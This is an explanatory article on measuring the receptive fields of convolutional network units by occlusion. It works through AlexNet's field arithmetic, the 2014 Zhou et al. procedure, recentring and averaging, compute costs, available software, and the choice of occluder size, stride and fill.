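# Measuring the receptive fields of convolutional network units by occlusion

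## Convolutional units and the theoretical size of their receptive fields

The receptive field of a unit in a convolutional neural network is the part of the input image that can affect the unit's activation. The network's design determines the outer limit of this region, so researchers can calculate the limit before training. A unit usually depends on a smaller region within that limit, which researchers have to measure because they can't calculate it from the design. One way to measure it is occlusion, in which researchers cover a small patch of an image, run the image through the network again, and record how much the unit's activation changes, then repeat this with the patch in other positions. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues applied this procedure to the hidden layers of two networks in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) and found that the deeper units depend on regions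 much smaller than the design allows.

A convolutional network takes in an image as a grid of pixels and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which computes new grids from the grids below it. A convolutional layer does this with kernels, which are small blocks of numbers, called weights, that the network learns in training. The layer places a kernel over one patch of its input, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products to get one activation. It then moves the kernel by a fixed number of positions, the *stride*, and repeats the calculation with the same weights. Once the kernel has covered the whole input, the activations form a grid called a *feature map*. A layer has many kernels, each of which produces its own feature map, and these maps are the input to the next layer.

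A *unit* is one such channel of a layer. It has a copy at every position of its feature map. The copies share the same weights and differ only in which patch of the image they cover. The unit's receptive field therefore has the same size at every position of the map, but a different location in the image.

Three further operations matter for the geometry. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces negative activations with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Despite its name, it is an operation, not a unit in the sense just given. Max pooling slides a window over one feature map and keeps the largest value in each window. With a stride of 2, it roughly halves the number of positions along each side. Padding surrounds a map with a border of zeros so that a kernel can be applied at the edge positions.

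The term "receptive field" is decades older than convolutional networks. Charles Sherrington used it in 1906 for the area of skin from which a stimulus could set off a dog's scratch reflex. In the late 1930s Haldan Keffer Hartline applied it to vision, recording from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve while he shone light on the retina. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel later found cells in the visual cortex of cats that fire for a bar or an edge at one orientation. Fu (2023), in *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traces modern convolutional and pooling layers back to their work through Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron of 1980. Physiologists had trouble defining the borders of receptive fields from the start. Hartline noted that the edge of a field depended heavily on how bright his light was and how far the retina had adapted to it. Kuffler (1953), in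 *Discharge Patterns and Functional Organization of Mammalian Retina*, mapped the field of a single ganglion cell in a cat's eye with a spot of light at 5, 50 and 500 times the threshold intensity. The mapped field grew with each increase, although on one side the border hardly moved between 50 and 500 times the threshold. He took the set of receptors that connect to the cell to be fixed, and the differences to reflect how much of that set his spot could reveal.

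### From kernels and strides to a size

In a convolutional network, the counterpart of Kuffler's fixed anatomy can be calculated exactly. *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (Long, Zhang and Darrell, 2014), which Zhou and colleagues cite for their theoretical sizes, defines the receptive field as the set of input pixels that are path-connected to a unit. A pixel belongs to the field if some chain of kernels and pooling windows leads from it to the activation, however weak the weights along that chain.

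The size of this set grows layer by layer. Suppose that every position of some feature map has a field of known width, and that the next layer has a kernel *k* positions wide. One activation of the next layer then depends on *k* neighbouring positions. The first of them contributes its whole field. Each of the other *k* − 1 extends the region by the distance, in input pixels, between neighbouring positions of the map. That distance is the *cumulative stride*, the product of the strides of all the layers so far. Hence:

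new size = old size + (kernel − 1) × cumulative stride

The calculation starts from a single pixel, with size 1 and cumulative stride 1. ReLU acts on one position at a time, so it counts as a kernel of width 1 and does not increase the size. Padding affects where the fields lie but not their size.

Both networks in the 2014 study use the architecture of AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition competition. It has five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5), with max pooling after the first, second and fifth. The input is 227 × 227 pixels. The first kernel is 11 pixels wide and moves 4 pixels at a time, so each conv1 unit has a field 11 pixels wide, and the fields of neighbouring units are 4 pixels apart. The pool1 window spans 3 conv1 positions, so its field is 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels wide, and its stride of 2 doubles the spacing to 8 pixels. The conv2 kernel spans 5 pool1 positions,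 so its field is 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 pixels wide. The field sizes of the remaining layers are calculated in the same way.

| Layer | Kernel | Stride | Theoretical field (pixels per side) | Cumulative stride after the layer | Feature map | Positions with the whole field inside the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 4 | 55 × 55 | all 3,025 |
| pool1 | 3 | 2 | 19 | 8 | 27 × 27 | all 729 |
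| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 51 | 8 | 27 × 27 | 529 of 729 |
| pool2 | 3 | 2 | 67 | 16 | 13 × 13 | 121 of 169 |
| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 99 | 16 | 13 × 13 | 81 of 169 |
| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 131 | 16 | 13 × 13 | 49 of 169 |
| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 163 | 16 | 13 × 13 | 25 of 169 |
| pool5 | 3 | 2 | 195 | 32 | 6 × 6 | 4 of 36 |

Conv1's large kernel adds only 10 of the final 195 pixels. Each 3-wide kernel from conv3 upwards adds 32, because by then one step on the feature map corresponds to 16 pixels of the image. Most of the theoretical size comes from the strides of early layers, which multiply the number of pixels that each later layer adds.

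The same sum can also be done from the top of the network down. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, start from a single activation at the top and calculate how many positions of each lower map it depends on. One pool5 activation depends on a square of 3 × 3 positions in conv5. The side of the square grows to 5 in conv4, 7 in conv3, 9 in pool2, 19 in conv2, 23 in pool1 and 47 in conv1, where the map has only 55 positions a side. The last step, down to the image, gives 195 pixels again, which is a check on the arithmetic.

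The layers above pool5 in AlexNet are fully connected and have no feature maps. Each activation in them depends on all 36 positions of every pool5 map, so its theoretical receptive field is the entire image.

### Where the fields lie, and what the border cuts off

Comparing a measured map with the theoretical field requires the field's location as well as its size, and the location depends on padding. Padding moves the first kernel position past the edge of the map. The shift in input pixels is the padding times the cumulative stride of the layers below. In AlexNet, conv2 has a padding of 2 on a map whose positions lie 8 pixels apart, which shifts the field by 16 pixels. Conv3, conv4 and conv5 each have a padding of 1 at a spacing of 16 pixels, which adds 48. The total is 64 pixels, which Araujo and colleagues also list for AlexNet, along with a field of 195 pixels and a cumulative stride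 of 32.

If the pixels along one side of the image are numbered from 0 to 226, the field of the first pool5 position begins at pixel −64, outside the image. Its centre is (195 − 1) / 2 = 97 pixels further along, at pixel 33. The other centres follow at intervals of 32, at pixels 65, 97, 129, 161 and 193. The six centres are symmetrical about pixel 113, the middle of the image, as expected.

Each field extends 97 pixels to either side of its centre. Along each dimension, the field centred at 97 runs from pixel 0 to 194 and the one centred at 129 from 32 to 226, so each just touches an edge of the image. All the others extend past an edge. Only 2 × 2 = 4 of the 36 positions therefore have their whole 195-pixel field inside the image. At a corner position, the image supplies 131 of the 195 pixels in each direction, or about 45% of the area. Padding fills the rest with zeros, which are added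 to the network's intermediate maps rather than to the image as black pixels.

This affects occlusion maps because an occluder can only cover pixels inside the image. If a pool5 unit's strongest response to a photograph comes from its copy in a corner, more than half of the theoretical receptive field lies outside the image, and the map for that photograph will make the unit's field look smaller and more lopsided than it really is. This problem is rare in the early layers but normal at pool5.

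### Two networks with one geometry

Zhou and colleagues compared two networks that share the architecture in the table. ImageNet-CNN learned to classify objects from 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and its top prediction is correct for 57.4% of test images. Places-CNN learned to classify scenes, such as bedrooms, streets and art galleries, from 2.4 million photographs in 205 categories, and its top prediction is correct for 50.0% of test images on scenes. The theoretical receptive fields are the same size in both networks, so any difference between their measured fields must come from training.

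A test in the same work shows that the training did make a difference. Zhou and colleagues ran about 200,000 images through both networks, roughly half of them pictures of objects from ImageNet and half pictures of scenes from another database. For each layer, they picked the 100 images with the largest average activation. At pool2, object pictures made up similar shares of these images, 55% for ImageNet-CNN and 47% for Places-CNN. At fc7, the second fully connected layer, the shares were 78% and 24%. The early layers of the two networks thus respond most strongly to similar images, while the late ones have specialised. The late units could plausibly also have come to depend on regions of different size.

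### The part of the field that a unit depends on

The theoretical size is an upper bound, but for many networks it is not very informative. Araujo and colleagues give 483 pixels for the 50-layer ResNet (2015) and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2 (2016). Input images for such networks are usually a few hundred pixels wide, so the theoretical size shows only that any pixel might affect a unit's output.

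Early evidence suggested that most pixels in a unit's theoretical receptive field matter little. Long and colleagues replaced each 16 × 16 pixel patch of a photograph with an average of the patches whose convolutional features were most similar, using features whose receptive fields were centred on the patch. The field of a conv3 feature is 99 pixels wide. If the features had blended everything inside that square, the replacements could have come from anywhere in the neighbourhood, and the picture would have been unrecognisable. Instead, the tyres of a bicycle and the eyes and nose of a cat reappeared in their proper places. The evidence is mainly visual, and the matching uses all the channels of a layer together, so it does not show what a single unit depends on. Still, it is hard to reconcile with influence being spread evenly over the theoretical field.

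Three notions of receptive field are in play, then, and they need separate names:

- The *theoretical receptive field* is the square of input pixels that can affect an activation at all, as computed from kernel sizes and strides.
- The *empirical receptive field* is the region that turns out to drive a unit when an experimenter covers parts of real images and measures the change in activation.
- The *effective receptive field* is the region of input pixels with a non-negligible influence on the unit, where the measure of influence is the gradient of the activation, roughly its rate of change as a pixel changes.

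Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) introduced the effective receptive field in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* and showed that it takes up only a fraction of the theoretical field. Physiologists had difficulty defining the borders of receptive fields, and the same difficulty arises with both the effective and the empirical field, because researchers have to decide how small an influence counts as none. For instance, Lan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) keep every pixel whose gradient exceeds 1% of the largest gradient in *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution by learning local dependency*. A different threshold would give a different size for the same network.

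The theoretical field has no such threshold. It also does not depend on the weights, so a pixel at its far corner, connected to the unit by a single chain of near-zero weights, counts as much as one in the middle. For a pool5 unit in either of the two networks, the theoretical field is a square of 195 × 195 pixels, or about 38,000 in all, but the calculation does not show which part of that square the unit uses.

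## Mapping one unit with a sliding occluder, step by step

The occlusion procedure of Zhou and colleagues only requires running images forward through the network. It needs no gradients and no inspection of the weights, so it works for any convolutional network whose activations a researcher can read. For one unit, the steps are as follows:

1. Run about 200,000 images through the network, roughly half of them scenes and half objects. For each image, note the unit's largest activation and the position on the feature map where it occurs.
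2. Keep the *K* images with the highest activations. These are the unit's *top images*.
3. For each top image, make many copies that differ only in the location of a randomised patch of 11 × 11 pixels, the *occluder*. The locations form a grid with a stride of 3 pixels.
4. Run every copy through the network and record how far the activation at the position from step 1 differs from its value for the uncovered image. The changes for one image, laid out by occluder location, form its *discrepancy map*.
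5. Shift each discrepancy map so that the position from step 1 lies at the origin.
6. Average the shifted maps over the *K* images.

The image set has to be large and varied because late units can be very selective. Zhou and colleagues found 23 units that respond to dogs or parts of dogs among the 256 pool5 units in ImageNet-CNN. They also found six units for lamps in Places-CNN, each for a different type. A few hundred photographs might not contain one good example for such a unit.

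Step 2 selects the images that activate the unit most strongly, so that covering an important patch can cause a large, easily seen drop in activation. After a ReLU, a unit that doesn't respond to an image has an activation of zero, and covering part of the image can't lower it further. Choosing images this way also biases the result towards what activates the unit most, a limitation discussed in a later section.

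### The change at one position

Write *a*(*x*, *p*) for the activation of the unit's copy at position *p* when the network receives image *x*. For top image number *i*, let *p*ᵢ be the position of the maximum, and let *x*ᵢ(*q*) be the image with the occluder centred on pixel *q*. The discrepancy map is then:

*D*ᵢ(*q*) = *a*(*x*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ) − *a*(*x*ᵢ(*q*), *p*ᵢ)

A large positive value means that the activation fell sharply when the occluder covered the patch around *q*.

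The same *p*ᵢ appears in both terms because a receptive field belongs to one copy of the unit. This is the step that people most easily get wrong. Suppose a unit in a middle layer responds to wheels, and a photograph shows a car from the side. The activation is 9 at the front wheel and 8 at the rear wheel, which lies outside the receptive field of the copy at the front wheel. When the occluder hides the front wheel, the activation there drops to 2, a change of 7. Taking the largest activation anywhere on the feature map would instead give a drop of only 1, from 9 to 8, because the copy at the rear wheel now has the maximum, and the most important patch in the picture would seem to matter very little.

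Summing the activations over the whole feature map causes a different error. Hiding the rear wheel then lowers the total about as much as hiding the front wheel, so both wheels appear in the occlusion map. That map reasonably shows where wheels activate the unit in this photograph, but it may cover an area far larger than any one copy of the unit can respond to.

The problem can occur even with only one wheel in the image. Neighbouring pool5 copies in the same row have fields whose centres are 32 pixels apart, so they share 163 of the 195 pixel columns in their fields. If the occluder weakens the best copy, a neighbour with nearly the same view can easily have the new maximum. Holding the copy's position fixed prevents this. With the position fixed, a patch entirely outside the chosen copy's theoretical field must produce no change beyond rounding error, so clearly nonzero values there mean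 the map contains a mistake.

Zhou and colleagues write of a "change in activation" and a "large discrepancy" but don't mention its sign. The formula above keeps the sign, so a patch that raises the activation when covered gets a negative value. A Python script by Fu (2022), based on their description, uses the absolute change. If covering some part of the field raises the activation in half the images and lowers it in the other half, signed changes can cancel in the average even though the unit depends on that part. Absolute changes can't cancel, but small random changes can't either, so the averaged map stays above zero wherever the occluder touches the field at all. It seems best to keep the signed map for each image, since the absolute map can always be computed from it but not the reverse.

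Fu's script at first added each recorded change to every pixel under the occluder. Wyeth Bair, his thesis supervisor, pointed out that this blurs the map as much as averaging it over a window the size of the occluder. Since August 2022 the script has added the change only to the occluder's central pixel. Some blur remains because each change reflects the loss of the whole occluded patch.

### Recentring

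A discrepancy map for a single photograph reflects both the unit's receptive field and the layout of that photograph. If a unit responds to dogs' heads, its map for one photograph will follow the outline of the head in it. Averaging the maps from many photographs removes much of what is specific to each and leaves the region that affects the unit across all of them.

The maps have to be shifted so that their fields coincide before they are averaged, because the strongest response comes from a different copy of the unit in each image. For example, the dog may be on the left in one photograph and on the right in another. Each copy's theoretical field has a known centre *c*ᵢ in input pixels, so the recentred map lists each change by its offset *d* = *q* − *c*ᵢ from that centre.

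This example uses a pool2 unit, whose receptive field is 67 pixels wide. The pool2 fields are centred every 16 pixels, from pixel 17 to pixel 209, in each direction. The maximum activation comes from the copy centred at pixel 113 in image A, in the middle of the picture, and from the copy centred at pixel 17 in image B, near the left edge. The table gives invented activation changes for one horizontal row of occluder positions in both images.

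| Offset from the field's centre | Occluder centre in A | Change in A | Occluder centre in B | Change in B | Sum divided by *K* = 2 | Sum divided by valid observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −24 | 89 | 2 | −7 (outside the image) | none | 1 | 2 |
| −12 | 101 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 113 | 6 | 17 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| +12 | 125 | 4 | 29 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| +24 | 137 | 2 | 41 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Without recentring, the average would have one peak of 4 at pixel 17 and another of 3 at pixel 113. Together they would stretch from pixel 5 to pixel 137, about twice the width of the largest region the unit can respond to. After recentring, the average has a single peak of 7 at the origin.

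Recentring aligns the copies of the unit, not the objects in the photographs. Since the centres of neighbouring pool5 fields are 32 pixels apart, a dog's head can be up to 16 pixels to either side of the nearest centre. This scatter makes the average wider than the map for any single picture. A description of the copy's field should include all of these positions, because the copy does respond to heads there.

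### Dividing by the number of observations

The first row of the table contains a gap. The field in image B begins 16 pixels outside the picture, and there is nothing there to cover. Dividing the sum by *K* treats the gap as a measured change of zero and makes the unit look less sensitive on its left side than on its right. Dividing by the number of images that supplied a value at that offset gives a symmetrical result, which is correct for these numbers. The averaged field is therefore:

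*F*(*d*) = (sum of *D*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ + *d*) over the images with a valid observation at *d*) / *n*(*d*)

Here *n*(*d*) is the number of such images. An observation is valid if the whole occluder fits inside the image at that location.

Zhou and colleagues say in their text that they average the recentred maps, and in a figure caption that they sum them. The two descriptions are consistent, because dividing the sum by *K* doesn't change the map's shape, but neither mentions gaps. Ignoring the gaps makes little difference for early layers, but it can matter a good deal at pool5, where 32 of the 36 positions have a field that extends past the border. For example, only 25 of the 36 positions leave room for an occluder 60 pixels to the left of the field's centre and 60 pixels above it. If a pool5 unit's maxima fall equally often on all 36 positions, dividing by *K* would understate the change there by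 about 31%.

Even after the correction, a single odd photograph can dominate the average where *n*(*d*) is small, so a published map should include the counts or omit offsets with only a few observations. Zeros from the padding also replace part of the input to a copy at the border, which may then rely more heavily on the remaining pixels. Discarding every image whose maximum lies at the border would avoid this problem, but at pool5 it would leave only the four central positions, and the search would have to go much further down the ranking to find *K* images.

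A grid with a stride of 3 causes another, less obvious gap. Neighbouring fields are 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels apart depending on the layer, and none of these is a multiple of 3, so after recentring, the occluder positions from different images fall on different pixels. The grids can align in three ways in each direction, or nine in two dimensions, so with 25 images any given offset would receive only about three observations. A simple remedy is to interpolate each discrepancy map to every pixel before shifting it. Another is to lay out each image's grid from the centre of the chosen field, so that the offsets match.

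In pseudocode, with interpolation and a count of valid observations added to the 2014 description, the whole procedure looks like this:

```
# Search, done once for all units of a network
for each image x in the image set:
    run x through the network
    for each unit: store its largest activation and the position p of it

# Mapping, for one unit u
top = the K images with the largest stored activation of u
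total, count = maps of zeros, indexed by offset from the field's centre

for each image x in top, with its stored position p:
    c  = centre of the theoretical field at p, in pixels
    a0 = activation of u at p for x
    for each occluder location q on the grid (stride 3):
        y    = copy of x with a random 11 x 11 patch centred on q
        D[q] = a0 - (activation of u at p for y)      # same p as for a0
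    interpolate D to every pixel between the grid points
    for each pixel q that D covers:
        total[q - c] += D[q]
        count[q - c] += 1

F = total / count, wherever count > 0
```

The average weights each image in proportion to the size of its changes, so a photograph with an activation of 60 counts for more than one with an activation of 30. Dividing each map by its *a0* first would express the changes as fractions and give the images comparable weight. Zhou and colleagues don't mention this step. It would change little when the activations of a unit's top images are fairly close together, as they often are.

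### What a run costs

An occluder 11 pixels wide that moves 3 pixels at a time has (227 − 11) / 3 + 1 = 73 positions along each side of the image. Each photograph therefore has 73 × 73 = 5,329 occluded copies, which Zhou and colleagues round to "about 5000". With *K* = 25 images, mapping one unit takes 25 × 5,329 = 133,225 forward passes, plus 25 for the uncovered images if their activations were not stored. The search through 200,000 images takes more passes, but it happens only once per network because each pass gives the activations of all units.

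Zhou and colleagues report field sizes for pool1, pool2, conv4 and pool5, which together have 992 units. Mapping them all at *K* = 25 would take about 132 million passes for each network. At 1,000 images a second, one unit would take a little over two minutes and all 992 would take about 37 hours. The actual total is somewhat lower, because a photograph that ranks among the top images of several units only needs to be swept once.

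Most of these passes are unnecessary in the early layers. A patch outside the theoretical field of the chosen copy of the unit can't change its activation, so one can skip it. An 11-pixel occluder overlaps a 67-pixel field at 77 positions along each axis, and a stride of 3 reaches at most 26 of them. That leaves about 26 × 26 = 676 occluded copies per image, an eighth of the total.

| Layer | Theoretical field (pixels per side) | Occluder locations that touch the field, at most | Share of all 5,329 | Passes per unit with *K* = 25 |
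|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 10 × 10 = 100 | 2% | 2,500 |
| pool2 | 67 | 26 × 26 = 676 | 13% | 16,900 |
| conv4 | 131 | 47 × 47 = 2,209 | 41% | 55,225 |
| pool5 | 195 | 65 × 65 = 4,225 | 79% | 105,625 |

The saving shrinks with depth, because a pool5 field covers most of the picture. Over all 992 units, the restriction cuts the total from 132 million passes to at most 53 million. Stopping each pass at the layer under study also saves computation. For a pool5 unit, this skips AlexNet's three fully connected layers, which have no influence on its activation.

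### What the published description leaves open

Zhou and colleagues don't give a value for *K* in the 2014 text. They mention two other numbers of images, 100 per layer for comparing the two networks and 60 per unit for online workers to name what the unit responds to, but they don't connect either number to the occlusion step. The project page of MIT CSAIL, the laboratory behind the study, doesn't give the value either. It lists a toolkit for visualising and segmenting units, and sample MATLAB code that uses a unit's "synthetic receptive field" to segment an image. Both descriptions are about using a finished field, and the page lists nothing for the occlusion runs that would produce one.

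Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016) give a number in *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics*, which shares three of the 2014 study's five authors. They compared an AlexNet-style network with recordings of human brain activity and mapped the network's units with the same procedure, using the 25 images that activated each unit most strongly. It is reasonable to guess that the 2014 study used a similar number, but neither text confirms it.

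Cichy and colleagues also explain how to segment an image with a finished field. They lay the unit's field over the photograph at every position of the feature map, multiply it by the activation there, and add up the results. They then highlight the area where the sum exceeds half of its maximum. An error in the field, such as a false lopsidedness from the border, would carry over into every segmentation made with it.

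Besides choosing *K*, someone who repeats the 2014 measurement has to decide how to treat the sign of the changes, how to handle gaps and how to align the grids. The description also doesn't specify whether each occluder gets a new random pattern. In Fu's script each one does, with every colour value drawn uniformly from the full range of the image.

For a master's project at Sorbonne Université, Nguyễn and Lambert (2022) programmed the whole procedure from the published description, deliberately without looking at earlier code. They applied it to AlexNet and to a network trained on images from an experiment on human orientation. They used the top 10 images per unit, which at a stride of 3 on a 227-pixel image requires 53,290 passes per unit. They report that the program works but is too slow for production use. Their success suggests that the published steps are complete enough to follow,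 though it doesn't show that two people who follow them will get the same field.

### Software

Ready-made tools run the sliding occluder but leave much of the rest to the user. One example is the *dnn_rf_sw* command in DNNBrain, a Python library for probing neural networks. It takes a network, a layer, one unit, a list of images, and the occluder's size and stride. It also takes a "metric" for reducing the unit's activation to one number, which can be the maximum, the mean, L1 (the sum of absolute values) or L2 (the square root of the sum of squares). With the maximum, a second wheel elsewhere in the image can keep the value high when the occluder covers the first. The command has no arguments for a fixed position, the occluder's fill or recentring.

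DNNBrain's tutorial, *Occluder Map*, performs the same calculation in Python for one photograph and one conv5 unit of AlexNet. It refers to Zhou and colleagues for the procedure and tells users to pick the top images beforehand with a separate command, *dnn_topstim*. Its example uses a stride of 2, which on a 227-pixel image would mean 109 × 109 = 11,881 copies, more than twice as many as in 2014. The tutorial describes the final step as an average but doesn't mention recentring. To get an empirical receptive field, a user would first have to change how the library reads the activation, then write their own code to locate each map's maximum, shift the maps and average them.

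MATLAB's *occlusionSensitivity* function maps the change in a channel's total activation as a mask moves over the image. The total is the right quantity for a classifier's output, where each class has a single score, but for a convolutional unit it combines the unit's copies at every position. The map therefore shows which parts of the image excite the unit at any position, rather than the receptive field of one copy.

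Fu's script is the closest of these to the 2014 procedure. It reads the unit at one position that the user supplies, covers only patches inside the theoretical field, and runs the network only as far as the layer of interest. If the image border cuts off part of the field, the script shifts the remainder to its proper place in the map. Unlike the original, it sets the occluder's width to a tenth of the field's width. The comment at the top of the file gives the stride as a third of the occluder's width, but the code uses half, so anyone who reports results from it should check which version they ran. The script produces a map for one image at a time and doesn't record which offsets lay outside the picture. Anyone averaging the maps must keep the count *n*(*d*) separately, or the average will understate the field wherever the border cut it off.

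## Choosing the occluder: size, spacing and fill

Zhou and colleagues used the same 11-pixel occluder for every layer. It spans more than half the width of the 19-pixel theoretical field at pool1, but about 6% at pool5. The maps are therefore much coarser, relative to field size, for early layers than for late ones, and some of the width of an early layer's map comes from the occluder itself.

### Size

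If a unit depends on a single pixel, every occluder that covers this pixel causes the same change, so the map has a plateau 11 pixels wide instead of a point. For the same reason, a map can extend past the region a unit depends on by half an occluder on each side. Nonzero values for a pool1 unit can spread over 19 + 10 = 29 pixels, about one and a half times the width of the largest region that can affect the unit. At pool5, the same occluder only increases the limit from 195 to 205 pixels.

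A simple model gives an idea of the error. Assume that covering a patch removes the sum of the influences of the pixels beneath it, and that these influences are all positive. The map is then the true pattern of influence, blurred by a box as wide as the occluder, and the variances add up:

(spread of the map)² = (true spread)² + (*w*² − 1) / 12

Here *w* is the occluder's width and the spread is the standard deviation along one axis, both in pixels. An 11-pixel occluder adds 10 to the measured variance. A true spread of 4 pixels, which is plausible for a pool1 unit, is measured as 5.1, which is 27% too large. A true spread of 20 pixels is measured as 20.2, which is about 1% too large. Real units aren't additive, so these figures are only a guide.

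An occluder can also be too small. A pool5 activation is the largest of nine neighbouring conv5 activations. If a small patch weakens only the largest of them, the pooled activation falls no lower than the second largest, so it may hardly change. The map then looks flat or speckled.

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, replaced each patch of an image with sampled content, recorded how a classifier's output changed, and compared different patch sizes. Replacing a single pixel had a measurable effect on AlexNet's prediction, which they had not expected. With patches that small, though, they found it hard to interpret which parts of the picture counted for a class and which against it. A patch 10 pixels wide gave a good compromise, and much larger patches gave blurry maps. They judged this by eye from example images.

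Fu sets the occluder's width to a tenth of the layer's theoretical receptive field and its stride to half that width, rounding both down to whole pixels. The table applies this rule to most of AlexNet's layers, for a field that lies wholly inside the image. Fu mapped only convolutional layers, so the rows for pooling layers are an extension of his work.

| Layer | Theoretical field | 11-pixel occluder as a share of it | Occluder under Fu's rule | Stride under Fu's rule | Positions per image under Fu's rule |
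|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 58% | 1 | 1 | 361 |
| conv2 | 51 | 22% | 5 | 2 | 576 |
| pool2 | 67 | 16% | 6 | 3 | 441 |
| conv3 | 99 | 11% | 9 | 4 | 529 |
| conv4 | 131 | 8% | 13 | 6 | 400 |
| conv5 | 163 | 7% | 16 | 8 | 361 |
| pool5 | 195 | 6% | 19 | 9 | 400 |

The rule keeps the compute per image roughly constant across layers and blurs each layer's map by about the same share of its theoretical field. But it relies on the theoretical field, most of which has little effect on deep units. If a pool5 unit depends on a region 60 pixels wide, a 19-pixel occluder spans almost a third of that region, and an 11-pixel one less than a fifth. For pool1, the rule gives a one-pixel occluder, which may be too small to produce a readable map.

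The two approaches also distort comparisons between layers in opposite ways. A fixed occluder enlarges the measured fields of early layers most, so fields seem to grow less with depth than they do. An occluder that grows with the theoretical field adds more pixels of blur at each deeper layer, so part of the measured growth comes from the occluder. One check is to map a few units from each layer again with an occluder half or twice as wide. If a map's width changes noticeably, that width partly reflects the size of the occluder.

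### Spacing

The stride mainly determines the amount of computation. With an 11-pixel occluder on a 227-pixel image, a stride of 1 needs 47,089 copies of each image, a stride of 3 needs 5,329, and a stride of 11, at which the patches tile the image, needs 400.

The drawback of tiling is that a small feature can fall on the boundary between two patches. If a unit responds to a cat's eye 8 pixels wide, each patch may cover only half of it. The unit may still respond to the visible half, so the map shows two weak changes, or none, instead of one strong one. An occluder of width *w* and stride *s* is certain to cover a feature completely at some position only if the feature is at most *w* − *s* + 1 pixels wide. For the 2014 settings, this limit is 11 − 3 + 1 = 9 pixels.

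For a conv5 unit, Fu's occluder has the same limit, since 16 − 8 + 1 is also 9. It uses 361 positions per image, whereas the 2014 grid has up to 58 × 58 = 3,364 positions that touch a conv5 field. However, its patch is wider and covers more of the surroundings along with the feature. A stride of up to half the occluder's width seems reasonable in most cases, because the occluder has already blurred away most of the detail that a finer grid would pick up. A stride wider than the occluder leaves strips of the image uncovered, so the map contains no information about them.

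### Where to record the change

Each run gives one number for a whole patch. Assigning that number to every pixel under the patch, as Fu's script did before Bair's correction, blurs the map a second time. For a unit that depends on one pixel, this turns the 11-pixel plateau into a triangle 21 pixels wide. In the additive model, the second blur adds another 10 to the variance, so a true spread of 4 pixels is measured as 6. That is 50% too large, compared with 27% after a single blur.

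People still credit the whole patch because doing so fills the gaps between grid points and gives a smooth picture without further work. Zintgraf and colleagues do this, giving each pixel the average change over all the patches that covered it. At a stride of 3, between 9 and 16 patches cover each interior pixel, while only one covers a corner pixel. If a program adds up the changes without dividing by these counts, the map fades towards the border of the image, even where the unit is equally sensitive, and has a faint grid pattern that repeats every 3 pixels.

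Crediting only the central pixel avoids both faults but leaves most of the map empty. For a conv5 unit, Fu's grid fills 361 of 26,569 pixels, in rows and columns 8 pixels apart. Before comparing the maps with others, he smooths them with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is one thirtieth of the field's width, or 5.4 pixels at conv5. This adds slightly more blur than Bair's correction removed, since crediting the whole 16-pixel patch would have blurred the map by a standard deviation of 4.6 pixels. Linear interpolation between the central pixels would blur it by about 3.3 pixels. Recording the central pixel is still better, because the blur is then a separate step that can be reduced or left out.

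### Signed and absolute changes

A unit's activation can fall when the occluder covers something that excites the unit, or rise when it covers something that suppresses it. The next table gives invented numbers for a unit whose activation is 10 in each of two images. As before, falls count as positive.

| Part of the field | Activation when covered, image A | Activation when covered, image B | Average signed change | Average absolute change | Average fall | Average rise |
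|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 4 | 4 | +6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Left | 13 | 13 | −3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Right | 7 | 13 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Far corner | 9.8 | 10.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the absolute map, the left and right of the field look the same, although whatever lies on the left suppresses the unit in both images and the right side has mixed effects. In the signed map, the right side looks as unimportant as the far corner. Averaging the falls and rises separately, as in the last two columns, distinguishes all four parts without extra runs.

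A fall in activation can have two causes. The occluder may have hidden an important feature, or its noise may have landed on an area where the unit responds more strongly to a blank. Fu argues that this makes the absolute value necessary. But both causes lower the activation, so they look the same in signed and absolute maps, and only a different fill can distinguish them.

Top images show more about what excites a unit than about what suppresses it. Their activations are already close to the highest in the set, so little in them can be suppressing the unit. Fu therefore repeated the measurement on the images with the lowest responses. He measured the convolutional layers' activations before the ReLU, where they can be negative, so covering part of such an image can still lower the activation.

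### What the patch contains

Covering a patch always means putting something else there, and every fill removes some properties of the original and keeps or adds others.

| Fill | What the patch then contains | How this can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Grey, or the average colour of the training images | A flat area with sharp edges | Parts of the image that were already flat and grey seem unimportant, and units tuned to edges may respond to the border |
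| Random noise | Fine detail, different in each draw | Fine texture seems unimportant, and the changes vary from draw to draw |
| Local mean | The average brightness and colour of the area | Smooth areas of colour seem unimportant |
| Blur | The coarse layout without fine detail | Large shapes seem unimportant |
| Generated content | A plausible continuation of the surroundings | Anything the generator can restore seems unimportant |

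Most networks subtract the average colour from their input, so a patch of exactly that colour reaches the first layer as zeros. This is the closest a convolutional network can get to receiving no input from the patch, and it is the main argument for a grey fill. But the zeros still form a square with visible edges unless the surroundings are also grey.

Noise has no flat areas and destroys any recognisable shape. However, its contrast is spread evenly over coarse and fine detail, while photographs have much less contrast in fine detail than in coarse. Fu warns that this unusually strong fine detail makes noise a poor fill for units that respond to such detail. For example, a unit might have an activation of 20 for gravel. If noise excites it about as much as gravel does, a noise patch over the gravel might lower the activation only to 18, while a grey patch would lower it to 5. The gravel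 would then seem hardly to matter in the noise map. A noise patch on smooth ground beside the gravel could even raise the activation.

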